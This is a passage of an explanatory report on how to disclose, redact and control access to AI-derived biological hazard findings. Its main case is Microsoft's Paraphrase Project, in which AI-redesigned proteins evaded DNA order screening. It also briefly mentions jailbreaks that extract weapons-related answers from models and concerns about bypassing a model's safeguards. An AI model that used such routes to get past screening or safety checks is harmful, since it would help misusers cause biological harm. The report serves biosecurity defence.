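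| 2. Consult | A handful of trusted advisers | Enough to judge the danger | Advisers disagree, or one of them passes it on |
| 3. Notify | People who can build a defence, then people who can install it | What the defence has to do | The group grows too large, or a recipient does nothing |
| 4. Agree on a release rule | Everyone who already knows | What will end the secrecy, and who decides | The rule is too vague to apply |
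| 5. Publish | The public | The result, perhaps without its hazardous details | Authors and reviewers argue about what to include |

### The Paraphrase Project

The best-documented example of this sequence is the Paraphrase Project, Microsoft's work with DNA companies. It found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some of the screening of DNA orders, and the screening was then improved.

| Date | What the team did |
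|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Found the flaw while preparing a case study for a workshop, and took it to two DNA manufacturers |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Worked on fixes in confidence for ten months |
| About July 2024 | Told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group |
| December 2024 | Posted a preprint |
| 2 October 2025 | Published the paper in *Science* |

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, began by working directly with the chief executives and chief scientists of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. They also showed their workshop paper to a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that one official came to the workshop carrying the paper and told Horvitz,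 "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team organised itself like the emergency groups that respond to software flaws.

In a 2025 Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two, and that the team had written its paper within a month. The team then had to find out whether the patches worked beyond the first case. Once it had confirmed that they did, it told the consortium's members about the flaw and, at the same time, described the patch and directed them to the updated software. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, said the members were grateful, partly because they could use a ready-made solution.

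Google Project Zero publishes 30 days after a fix comes out. Under that rule, a patch that took two weeks would have led to publication about six weeks after the first report, before the end of 2023. The Microsoft team would still have been checking how well the patches worked, and many DNA companies would have learned of the flaw at the same time as the public. The ten months of confidential work therefore seem worthwhile.

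The next 15 months are harder to justify. Wittmann said the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how, far longer than it spent on the first patch. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. The public did learn the main result sooner. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported the flaw and the patches in December 2024. But according to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version it received because it was too vague for others to reproduce the work. The journal accepted the paper after the team arranged for vetted researchers to apply for the withheld material.

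Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), who co-wrote the paper, said the published version restored a lot of information the preprint had left out. Releasing the shorter version first let the team see how people reacted before deciding whether to say more. Alexanian also said that some scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

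Nearly everything known about this timetable comes from people who took part and have reason to think well of it. They are open about how long it took, though, and Alexanian said, "Let's do it faster next time."

### Why this case had a fix

The project could borrow from software practice because the flaw was in a defence that companies could correct and test on a computer. It could also reach more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, many of them competitors, through an industry group. Drug developers and health agencies, who would have to respond if an existing drug stopped working, don't all belong to one such group.

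*Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, says that the flaws researchers study most tend to appear in several screening tools at once. These flaws often come from a change in biological understanding or from problems in public data that all the tools use. Someone who finds a flaw in one tool should therefore assume that its rivals have it too and try to tell all the companies at about the same time, whereas someone who finds a bug in one company's web browser can usually report it to that company alone. If the companies aren't told together, the first one's update could reveal the flaw while the others are still exposed.

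### Securing the finding and choosing whom to tell

To secure an AI-derived finding, the holder first lists every copy, which may include a chat history, an agent's log files, files on a rented cloud computer and a draft conference abstract. The holder also has to switch off automatic uploads, because a research agent with permission to post code could publish the finding before anyone has read it. An administrator can lock a folder without knowing what is in it. Deleting everything is usually a mistake, because people building a defence may need the details later.

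Next, the holder consults a few advisers. At least one should understand the biology, another should know how attackers behave, and one should have no stake in the result. They can begin with a general description of the possible harm and ask for details only if they can't judge the danger without them.

Governments know more about attackers than most advisers do, but information disclosed to them may spread. One of the experts whom Atanda and colleagues consulted for RAND's framework warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need it. A holder should therefore speak to a named official before sending any documents, and ask who else will see them and where they will be stored. This risk does not justify avoiding governments altogether. The Microsoft team got its most useful early advice from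 an official, in time to stop the paper from circulating at the workshop.

Consultation can easily take months if the holder starts by asking whether to publish. Some of the Microsoft team's advisers thought nobody should ever share this kind of information, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The screening companies could start on a patch before that disagreement was settled. The holder should first ask advisers narrower questions, such as who could fix the problem and what those people would need, and agree a date for the answers. The decision on publication can wait until the fix is under way.

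For the third step, the Microsoft team judged that it could safely tell anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, compared withholding the information from such people to putting up a door behind someone who is already in the room.

The test is a good guide to how much a person would learn, but it doesn't show that they are trustworthy or can help. A skilled person may also never have thought of the experiment, and telling them would then create the attention hazard that secrecy was meant to avoid. A better rule would require both that the person can contribute to a defence and that they would gain little ability to do harm. Some essential people will fail the second condition, such as a factory manager who knows nothing about the hazard but has to prepare a production line for a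 new vaccine. The manager can be told what to make and by when, but not how the hazard arises.

People who build a defence should usually hear before people who only install it, because this keeps the group small during the riskiest period. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of letting the secret out, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten people and 64% with 50. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the consortium's members could reasonably wait until there was something for them to install.

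Confidentiality agreements reduce leaks, but they can also stop a warning from reaching people who need it. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners who used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to look for software flaws had initially asked for confidentiality. Anthropic later changed the terms so that the partners could share key information more widely. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a stricter arrangement, in which researchers who report ways to get weapons-related answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through the companies' reward programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't tell outsiders without express consent. If another company's model has the same weakness, the researcher may be unable to tell that company. An agreement should therefore name the other groups that the finder may warn, and allow more to be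 added.

The opposite problem is a recipient who does nothing. In Gleave's experience, AI companies listen but dispute how serious a problem is and set their own timetable for fixing it. The holder should ask each recipient to reply by a set date and know whom to approach next if no reply comes, such as an industry body or a regulator.

### A date, a condition or a review

While the defence is being built, the people who know about the finding should agree on when the secrecy will end. There are three basic rules.

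| Rule | Where it works best | What happens if no countermeasure is coming | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish on a fixed date | Someone can fix the problem and wants to avoid bad publicity | The finding comes out with nobody protected | The public |
| Publish when a condition is met | Someone is building a defence, and others can check it | The finding stays secret indefinitely, although nobody chose that | Researchers and patients who could have benefited |
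| Review at intervals | The danger or the available defences may change | The holder has to decide again each time, but may get into the habit of saying no | The holder and the reviewers, who must keep working on it |

A fixed disclosure date works in software because it pressures the company responsible. Schneier (2025) repeats his 2007 point that coordinated disclosure remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat." In most of biology, full disclosure would mainly threaten the public. A fixed date still makes sense when a company is ignoring a screening flaw it could fix. Even then, whoever holds the details of the flaw can withhold them and publish only that the company has not acted.

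In the Paraphrase Project, Microsoft delayed public disclosure until protective measures were in place and "widely adopted". This is the right kind of rule for a flaw with a fix, but people could disagree about what counts as wide adoption. A more exact rule might require that the companies that together make 90% of synthetic genes have installed the update and passed a test, and that a named person confirm this. Requiring every company to update would let the slowest one hold up publication indefinitely.

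Conditions that depend on medical countermeasures need even more care. "When there is a vaccine" could mean when a laboratory has a promising candidate, when a regulator approves it, when a government has a stockpile, or when most people have been vaccinated. These events can be years apart. The condition should refer to doses that are ready to use, because approval alone doesn't protect anyone from a disease that spreads easily.

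Reviews are most useful when nobody can predict how long a defence will take. Diggans would like the screening study repeated every six months because AI tools change fast, and six months is also a reasonable interval for reconsidering a withheld finding. Under the rediscovery model described earlier, a finding that others would reach once a year on average has a 39% chance of being rediscovered within six months and 63% within a year, so an annual review would often come too late.

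The three rules work better together. The holder could wait for a condition to be met, review the decision every six months in case that condition is no longer realistic, and set an outer date, perhaps two years away. On that date, people who had no part in the original decision, and so have no need to defend it, would decide whether to publish.

If no countermeasure is coming, the people deciding on disclosure should first check that the developers who could start work on one know about the problem. If experts have tried to develop one and failed, the finding may have to stay secret for as long as possible. That can be the right decision, but someone should make it openly within the group and give reasons. The group should also release any parts that are safe to publish.

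Delaying publication is harder on some holders than on others. Microsoft could pay staff to work on one paper for two years. A doctoral student who can't publish for two years may not get a job, and a rival who publishes the same finding first will usually get the credit. Small screening companies have to pay engineers to fix a flaw that they can't yet mention to customers. Patients, usually without knowing it, may wait longer for treatments that depend on the withheld result.

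Some of these losses are easy to reduce. A journal could record the date of a confidential submission, so researchers can later prove they were first. Funders could count withheld work when they award grants, and could pay for the repairs they ask small companies to make. Without this help, the people who lose most by waiting have a good reason to publish without telling anyone first.

### When to release a finding early

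The release rule should list four events that would end the wait, because people make poor decisions about this in a hurry. If any of them occurs, the holder should warn defenders at once, then tell the public only what the event makes necessary.

After a leak, the holder first needs to find out what has become public, which could be anything from a rumour that a laboratory is hiding something to a complete method on a website. Confirming a rumour can draw attention to it, so a brief statement or no comment may be best. If the method is already circulating, there is little reason to keep it from defenders, who should get full details quickly. The holder still shouldn't repost it or tell the public where to find it.

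If another group finds the same method, the holder should contact it privately and invite it to join the existing arrangement. If the group agrees, the method can stay secret, although two independent discoveries suggest that a third may be close. If the group insists on publishing, the holder should ask for the publication date and pass it to everyone working on a defence. The holder may also persuade the group to leave out the most dangerous details.

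When there is evidence that someone is misusing a method, police and security agencies should hear first, since a public announcement could warn the suspect. The reasoning behind Google Project Zero's seven-day deadline for software flaws already under attack partly applies, because the attacker already has the method and possible victims need to protect themselves. But secrecy may still keep the method from imitators. The public needs to know how to recognise the danger and what to do about it, which rarely requires publishing the method.

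If the disease in a natural outbreak begins to behave as a withheld finding describes, doctors may urgently need to know which tests might miss it or which drugs might fail. Health authorities in the affected countries should get this part of the finding within hours, followed by the laboratories working on treatments. Even a week's delay could lead to the loss of more lives than the disclosure puts at risk.

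A holder can prepare for all four events by writing a short warning in advance, with the hazardous details removed. Two named people should have the power to send it without calling a meeting. Requiring both to agree gives some protection against false alarms, such as a fabricated report of a leak meant to force publication.

### Proposals for a shared reporting channel

The Paraphrase Project depended heavily on personal contacts. Horvitz could reach chief executives and White House officials, but most people who find something dangerous cannot. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, US officials also used back channels in 2026, when they worried that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to block foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department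 has since lifted its restrictions. That dispute was about hacking, and SecureBio fears that similar improvisation would be much more dangerous in biology, where the risks are harder to measure.

Several groups have proposed a more orderly process. An early example, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, was published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It proposed a clearinghouse that would receive evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous and pass the important reports to people who can defend against it. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture.

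*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would sort reports of AI flaws by subject. Companies and government agencies would subscribe to the subjects that concern them, and researchers who follow the rules in good faith would have legal protection. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a general reporting system for AI flaws and notes that one flaw often affects several companies' models, so someone has to coordinate many organisations.

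Sorting by subject would need changes for biology, where even a short notice may be an attention hazard, so a person would have to decide who receives each biological report. The centre should hold as little detail as possible, because a database of dangerous findings would be an obvious target for spies. It could keep a short description and leave the full material with the finder until a defender needs it.

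An article in War on the Rocks calls for the United States to create an AI Threat Fusion Center, which would let AI companies and the government exchange classified information, including about biological threats. Companies would gain intelligence they currently lack, but classified warnings would be hard to share with foreign vaccine developers and DNA companies, whose help might be essential.

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new body for the life sciences. Several of the same people suggest, in a related paper described by Atanda and colleagues, that such an authority should offer technical help and let scientists report incidents without being punished for them. This protection is probably the most important feature of a reporting channel, since many people who find a hazard will have created it themselves, sometimes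 by accident.

None of these proposals had produced a dedicated public channel for AI-derived biological findings by December 2026, as far as published sources show.

The closest thing to a working disclosure channel is the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, which covers only DNA screening. It maintains a shared definition of which genetic sequences should cause concern. Its members have coordinated several responses to possible flaws in screening tools, including the Paraphrase Project. Alexanian and colleagues report that the consortium has data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity practice and is setting up a permanent working group to connect people who find flaws with those who maintain the tools.

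The consortium has more than 30 member organisations, including all the major providers of screening tools and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Its test sets let members check whether their screening is up to date, which could help show when a release condition has been met. In a 2026 appeal, *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, it said it had money only until the end of the year and asked for between $162,500 and $539,800 to continue through 2027. Membership fees bring in a little over $100,000 a year. Governments and AI companies could easily cover the difference, and they would lose a good deal if the group had to cut back just as screening laws come into force.

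Someone who finds a flaw in screening can therefore go to this consortium or to IBBIS, which hosts it. Alexanian wants IBBIS to build a system so that, before a paper comes out, AI developers can warn the people who need to respond. Someone who learns that a vaccine or drug might fail has no equivalent contact and would have to approach a national health agency or a trusted specialist and hope they know whom to call.

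## Choosing what to publish and what to leave out

Before publishing, the holder has to decide which parts of the study to release. For findings of intermediate risk, RAND advises leaving out hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data. But a study contains many kinds of detail, and they help different people. Sometimes the only dangerous detail is a single line in a data file, and the methods are harmless.

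### What each part of a study gives away

| Part | What most readers gain | What defenders gain | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a result | Very little | A reason to ask questions | A hint that something is worth looking for |
| General finding | Most of what they need | The kind of threat to prepare for | Knowledge of what is possible |
| Statistics | A way to judge the result | A sense of how urgent it is | An estimate of the work involved |
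| Methods | A way to check and reuse the work | A way to test a defence | Instructions |
| Sequences | Usually little | Something to screen for | A design they didn't have to find |
| Code | A tool to reuse | A source of test cases | A source of further designs |
| Data | Material for new studies | Material for better detection | Material for other models |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do | The same | The same, beyond the developer's control |

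The general finding usually has most of the public value. A health official who learns that a common test can miss altered forms of a disease can order a second test without knowing what the alterations are. Authors can also choose how specifically to state the finding. Naming the type of test reveals more than saying "a common test", and naming the brand reveals even more.

Just knowing that a result exists can help a competitor. Many people give up searching for something that may not exist, but someone who knows that another team succeeded has a reason to continue. This matters most when the result is surprising.

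Statistics are usually harmless to publish, but an exact success rate can help a misuser plan. If a paper reports that one design in 20 worked, a misuser can calculate that 59 designs would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%). A range such as "between 1% and 10%" would show officials that the method is practical without allowing such a precise plan. Lists of failed attempts also need care, because a misuser could use them to avoid repeating those failures.

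Authors can treat the different parts of their methods separately. Controls and statistical tests help reviewers judge whether the result is sound, and rarely help anyone do harm. The steps that turn a design into a working product are much more likely to be dangerous.

An exact sequence is often the best thing to withhold. Few readers need it, a screening company can receive it privately, and a long sequence is hard to guess. But withholding it achieves little if the paper comes with the model, code and settings that produced it, because a reader can use them to regenerate the sequence. Authors therefore have to work out the easiest way a reader could regenerate whatever they withhold, given everything they publish.

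One participant at the National Academies workshop disagreed that ready-to-run packages are riskier than untidy code, and thought source code could be more dangerous because people can adapt it in ways its writers never intended. Both views may be right, because a package helps beginners while source code helps programmers. Authors who are mainly worried about misuse by beginners could publish the source code without a polished package, though AI coding agents make it easier for beginners to use such code.

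Data are harder to judge because they may be most dangerous when used in someone else's model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for five levels of control over biological data. The controls would focus on new virus data, especially measurements that connect a pathogen's genes to its behaviour, and leave most biological data open. On this view, a small table of laboratory measurements may need more protection than a huge collection of natural sequences.

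Model weights are the hardest part to assess because nobody knows everything users will do with them. One workshop participant gave the example of AlphaFold, which its developers built to predict protein shapes. Other researchers later found ways to use it to design new proteins.

### One study published in three ways

Suppose a fictional plant called tarn moss cracks stone walls, and builders keep it out with a coating called K. A research team asks an AI model to design altered mosses. In a simulation, 12 of the 200 designs grow through the coating, but a second layer stops all 12.

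| Version | What the public reads |
|---|---|
| Full publication | "Our model designed 200 altered mosses, and 12 grew through coating K in a simulation. Two layers of K stopped them all. We are publishing the designs, procedure, code, data and model." |
| Redaction | "An AI model designed altered mosses, and a few grew through a widely used coating in a simulation. A second layer stopped them all. We are withholding the designs, procedure and model." |
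| Bare notice | "We are withholding a result about the protection of buildings because someone could use it to cause damage. We will review this decision in June 2027." |

Full publication lets other scientists check the simulation and manufacturers test new coatings against the 12 designs, but it also gives those designs to vandals.

The redacted version still includes the advice builders most need, which is to apply a second layer. A vandal learns that some moss can get through some coating, but has to work out which moss and which coating. The main loss is that outside scientists can't check the simulation. If the 12 successes came from a programming error, builders may spend a lot of money on coating they don't need.

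The bare notice gives builders nothing to act on. It may also reveal more than the team intended, because readers can guess the subject if the team has studied only tarn moss for ten years. A shared register that lists notices from many laboratories anonymously would make guessing harder.

Redaction works well in this example because the team can describe the defence without revealing the attack. That isn't always possible. If the only defence were a new ingredient that blocked one way through the coating, naming the ingredient would show a vandal what to try. The team would do better to tell manufacturers privately and publish the details after they had changed their products.

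### The disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) arranges choices about what to publish into a four-level "disclosure ladder". The ladder was designed for AI safety research, so it mentions prompts and model weights rather than DNA, but its levels are easy to apply to biology.

| Level | What the researchers release | In the tarn moss example |
|---|---|---|
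| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, test procedures, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | The full paper and all its files |
| L1: public with redactions | The public material without details that would give someone a dangerous capability, and a recorded reason | The redacted paper |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who accept agreed terms | The 12 designs, to two laboratories |
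| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material once the risk falls or protections exist | A notice now, and the designs after manufacturers improve the coating |

A holder can combine levels. The moss team could publish the redacted paper, send the designs to two laboratories and promise to reconsider wider release in a year.

The ladder separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. *Epistemic Norms* compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep manufacturing methods private, so outsiders can judge whether a drug is safe without being able to make it.

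The comparison works better for claims of safety than for claims of danger. A company can publish good evidence that a filter blocks 98% of hazardous requests without publishing the requests. But the best evidence that a dangerous design works is often the design itself and the test results. A reader who can't see either has to trust the authors or someone who has checked their work.

Delayed release requires the researchers to register immediately that they are withholding something, and why. *Epistemic Norms* would have a committee approve each restriction. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert on the subject. Its members would have to record five things:

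- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how bad it could be
- whether redaction, controlled access or another measure would reduce the risk
- which level of the ladder applies
- the date or event that will prompt another review.

If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would then show the level, the categories of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the decision. A new committee would then review it, and at least half of its members would be new to the case.

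A public log makes it harder to pass off an embarrassing result as a dangerous one, because named people have to sign the claim. It can also protect the authors' credit if they publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld paper, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Anyone who receives the paper later can repeat the calculation to confirm that the authors haven't changed it. The authors should add random text to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone could guess a short secret and use the hash to check the guess.

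For biology, the ladder's main weakness is that the public learns at every level that something exists. That could be an attention hazard, and spies would learn from the names in the log whom to approach. For most findings of intermediate risk, a vague public entry still seems worthwhile. For the most dangerous ones, the holder could register the decision confidentially with a trusted body and delay the public entry until defenders are ready.

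### Leaving viral data out of a model

A developer can also withhold information from a model by removing it from the training data. EvolutionaryScale did this with its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that the company had removed millions of viral sequences, including some from select agents, which are pathogens tightly regulated under US law. It also filtered out keywords related to pathogens. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

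According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, ESM3 performed "substantially worse" on virus-related tasks without the viral data, and Evo 2 declined similarly. Sofroniew said ESM3 kept most of its general usefulness but got worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness, which is roughly how well a virus reproduces and spreads.

The exclusion is meant to cause this loss, but the loss also affects surveillance laboratories that want to predict which new variants of a virus will spread and vaccine developers who want to know how a virus may change. Sofroniew acknowledged that many researchers use models like ESM to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that the exclusion made ESM3 less valuable to them. The company plans to keep weighing whether to include such sequences in future models.

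The effect of the exclusion depends on what other tools people can use. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that tools without AI can still do about as well on certain tasks, such as predicting some traits of viruses. For those tasks, the exclusion hinders vaccine researchers less, but it also does less to prevent misuse.

### The 2026 study of AI-designed viruses

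In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the study on 6 August, and Guerra discussed it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September.

The researchers released nearly everything. Other scientists can download the data used for additional training, the code, the specialised models and the genomes of the new viruses, and can ask for physical materials. The published availability statement lists nothing as withheld. The main restriction came earlier, when Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes.

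King and colleagues argued that the work was safe because they used harmless bacteria, based their designs on a well-understood natural virus and took extra laboratory precautions. They also cited earlier evidence that the data exclusion prevents the pretrained Evo 2 models (those without additional training) from designing viruses that infect people. They advised anyone designing whole genomes to consult safety and security specialists throughout the project. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* points out that such precautions are largely voluntary.

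These are good reasons for publishing the genomes of viruses that attack only bacteria, but they are less convincing as a long-term argument for releasing the models. Arc Institute, the research organisation where several of the scientists work, claims in *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) that the exclusion prevents both accidental and intentional misuse for designing pathogens. That claim is too strong for a model that anyone can download and modify. Scientific American reports that people have already adapted it for other tasks.

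The exclusion therefore made the released models less capable with certain viruses, but that effect may not be permanent. It is also unclear how much a model can infer about excluded viruses from others in its training data. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers don't yet understand how training data translate into a model's abilities.

### How redaction fails

AI can sometimes fill in details removed from a paper. A redacted method may be a series of ordinary steps with a few missing, and an AI system may find the missing ones in other papers. Coding agents rebuilt a closed design tool from little more than an abstract and the tool's training data, which shows that a short description can be enough for some tasks.

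A simple calculation shows how quickly the protection can disappear. Suppose a redacted procedure involves five choices, with four plausible options for each:

4^5 = 1,024 combinations

Trying every combination at a rate of one a week would take almost 20 years. If an AI system finds papers that rule out two options for each choice, only 32 combinations remain (2^5), which would take about seven months. If the redacted paper also reveals two of the five choices, eight remain. The protection is weaker still if a misuser can test each choice separately, because they would have only 20 options to try even without the AI.

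Before publishing, authors could test whether AI can fill in what they left out by asking specialists who haven't seen the full paper to reconstruct the missing part with it, on secure computers and without doing any experiments. If the specialists succeed in an afternoon, the authors need to remove more. A failure is only somewhat reassuring, because next year's AI systems may do better. No published study seems to have measured how often AI can restore redacted passages in biology papers.

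Blacking out two lines of a 30-page method would also show a misuser which two lines to work on. It is safer to describe the whole method in more general terms and state once, at the start, that some details are missing for security reasons. Concealing the omission would protect the details better, but scientists who tried the method would waste months wondering why it didn't work, and would have good reason to distrust the authors' next paper.

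Redacting a final paper does not remove earlier versions. The study by King and colleagues appeared as a preprint in September 2025, 11 months before *Science* published it. If a reviewer had found a dangerous detail in the meantime, the journal could have removed it from its own version but not from the copies people had already downloaded. Drafts also survive in conference slides, student theses and code repositories, which normally keep old versions of every file. Even in the final PDF, a black box drawn over text may leave the words underneath for anyone to copy.

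The Paraphrase Project followed a safer order by posting a shorter preprint first and adding detail later.

When methods are withheld, the greatest harm to honest scientists is that they can't repeat the work. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 alarming claims are false. If independent teams repeat every study, confirm all the true claims and catch 80% of the false ones, 76 claims remain, of which six, or 8%, are false. Without replication, officials have to treat all 100 as possibly true, and 30% are false. False claims could lead governments to buy the wrong vaccines or restrict useful research. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that being too vague about a danger can also impede work on countermeasures.

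Openness doesn't guarantee replication either. In a pilot survey for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten papers on AI alignment cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is small and from another field, but it suggests that some redacted papers would have gone unchecked even if published in full. Still, scientists who begin to doubt an open paper can go back and check it, while for a redacted paper they need help from its authors, who may not want to give it to people who doubt their work. Giving a vetted team the full version before publication would solve much of this problem.

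### The case for openness

Many scientists would publish in full unless there were an exceptional reason not to. Gitter argued at the workshop for "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs. Under this approach, researchers would consider the most harmful projects much earlier and might decide not to do them. Open sharing has helped biological AI tools improve quickly, and it lets scientists with small budgets use the same methods as large companies. Redaction can also give the public false confidence if someone seeking to misuse the work can restore the missing details with AI.

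Withholding can also hurt a scientist's career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by an academic who serves on promotion committees, says that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and that most still wouldn't give similar credit for a tool with restricted access. Unless universities change this, they will reward researchers for the riskier choice of releasing tools openly.

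The best answer to the case for openness is to publish nearly all of a study and withhold only the few details that a misuser needs and most other people don't. In the tarn moss example, builders lose almost nothing if the team withholds the 12 designs. The people who propose limits on biological data and tools also want the vast majority of them to stay open.

Redaction can still be useful even if AI might restore the missing detail. If AI can't restore it, the redaction protects people, and if AI can restore it easily, vaccine researchers can do the same, so withholding it barely hinders them. An important exception arises when a careful researcher uses an AI service that refuses to discuss the subject, while a misuser chooses an open model that doesn't. The redaction then mainly obstructs the careful researcher, and the authors should either give such people direct access or publish the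 detail.

Withholding is harder to justify for a whole model than for a detail in a paper. Removing the viral data from ESM3 made it worse for everyone who uses it to study viruses, most of whom are trying to prevent disease, whereas removing one sequence from a paper affects very few people. But a developer that plans to release a model's weights can't correct a mistake afterwards, so excluding the most dangerous data may still be reasonable. The developer should measure how much worse the model becomes at vaccine and surveillance tasks, and publish the result so others can judge whether the exclusion was worth it.

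## Giving vetted researchers access to the withheld part

Some scientists need what a redacted paper leaves out, to check the result or to build a defence. Controlled access lets them see it without making it public. A steward, either the authors or an organisation acting for them, keeps the withheld material and decides who may see it. This works well for material of intermediate danger but poorly for the most dangerous material, because a scheme with many users that runs for years will probably leak.

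### From request to release

The best-documented scheme covers the withheld part of the Paraphrase Project, which found a flaw in DNA screening. IBBIS, a Geneva-based nonprofit, runs it. According to Microsoft and a Microsoft Research podcast, a request goes through these steps:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
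3. If the committee refuses, the applicant receives a list of reasons and can reply.
4. If it approves, the applicant signs a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.
5. IBBIS releases the material.

The project's authors sorted the material into three tiers according to how much it could help someone who wanted to do harm.

| Tier | What it contains | How it could help a misuser |
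|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Protein sequences that AI had redesigned | Saves the work of generating them |
| Middle | The same sequences, with a record of which ones screening caught | Saves the work of testing them |
| Highest | The software that produced them | Produces more of them |

For each item, the authors asked whether publishing it would make it any easier to cause harm than it already was with public tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said this comparison let them publish more than they otherwise would have.

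The entry rules draw on the checks DNA manufacturers run on their customers. Alexanian said the team thought about what should rule an applicant out, rather than what should let one in. Most people should get access if they have a reason for wanting the data and either belong to a recognisable institution or can explain why they don't. This rule is reasonable here because the companies had already patched their screening tools, but it would be much too generous for a method with no countermeasure.

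The scheme is meant to last indefinitely. Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material. It took the idea from a Stanford study of AI whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and a trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close. Planning for a successor is sensible, since IBBIS launched only in February 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The plan for declassification is vaguer, as Microsoft mentions no review date or test for deciding that the risk has fallen. Without one, material could stay restricted simply because nobody reconsiders it.

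*Science* had rejected an earlier version of the paper as too vague, and its peer reviewers later asked for some of the sensitive details. The scheme dealt with both problems by letting a qualified sceptic get the data and repeat the study. Because of the endowment, access also doesn't depend on the authors still answering emails in ten years. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. This account comes from the authors, and the journal's editors don't seem to have published their own reasons.

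Fourteen months after the paper came out, there seem to be no published figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or refused, or how long they waited. The closest available figure is for a separate scheme at the research organisation Biohub, where scientists fill in a *Request for Research Access* form to use restricted keywords or sequences with its biological models. Biohub says a review may take up to 30 days. Alexanian called the IBBIS scheme a pilot and hoped that people who failed to get access would explain why. IBBIS should publish annual totals, which would give away very little. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is careful, approves everybody, or has received any applications.

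### Biosecurity Data Levels

The IBBIS scheme protects the files from one finished study, but laboratories keep producing new pathogen data that AI developers can use to train models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes restricting a narrow set of such data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are named after laboratory biosafety levels but are otherwise unconnected to them.

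| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Access on request, with logs, alerts for unusual use and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Which hosts a virus can infect, and how well it survives outdoors or escapes detection, for families that could cause animal pandemics | The same, plus proof of identity, physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
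| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness or resist immunity and treatment | The same, plus approval of each use and work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | The same, plus screening in advance and stricter identity checks |

In the secure environments for levels 3 and 4, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it. The code runs on isolated computers, and staff check the results before they leave the environment.

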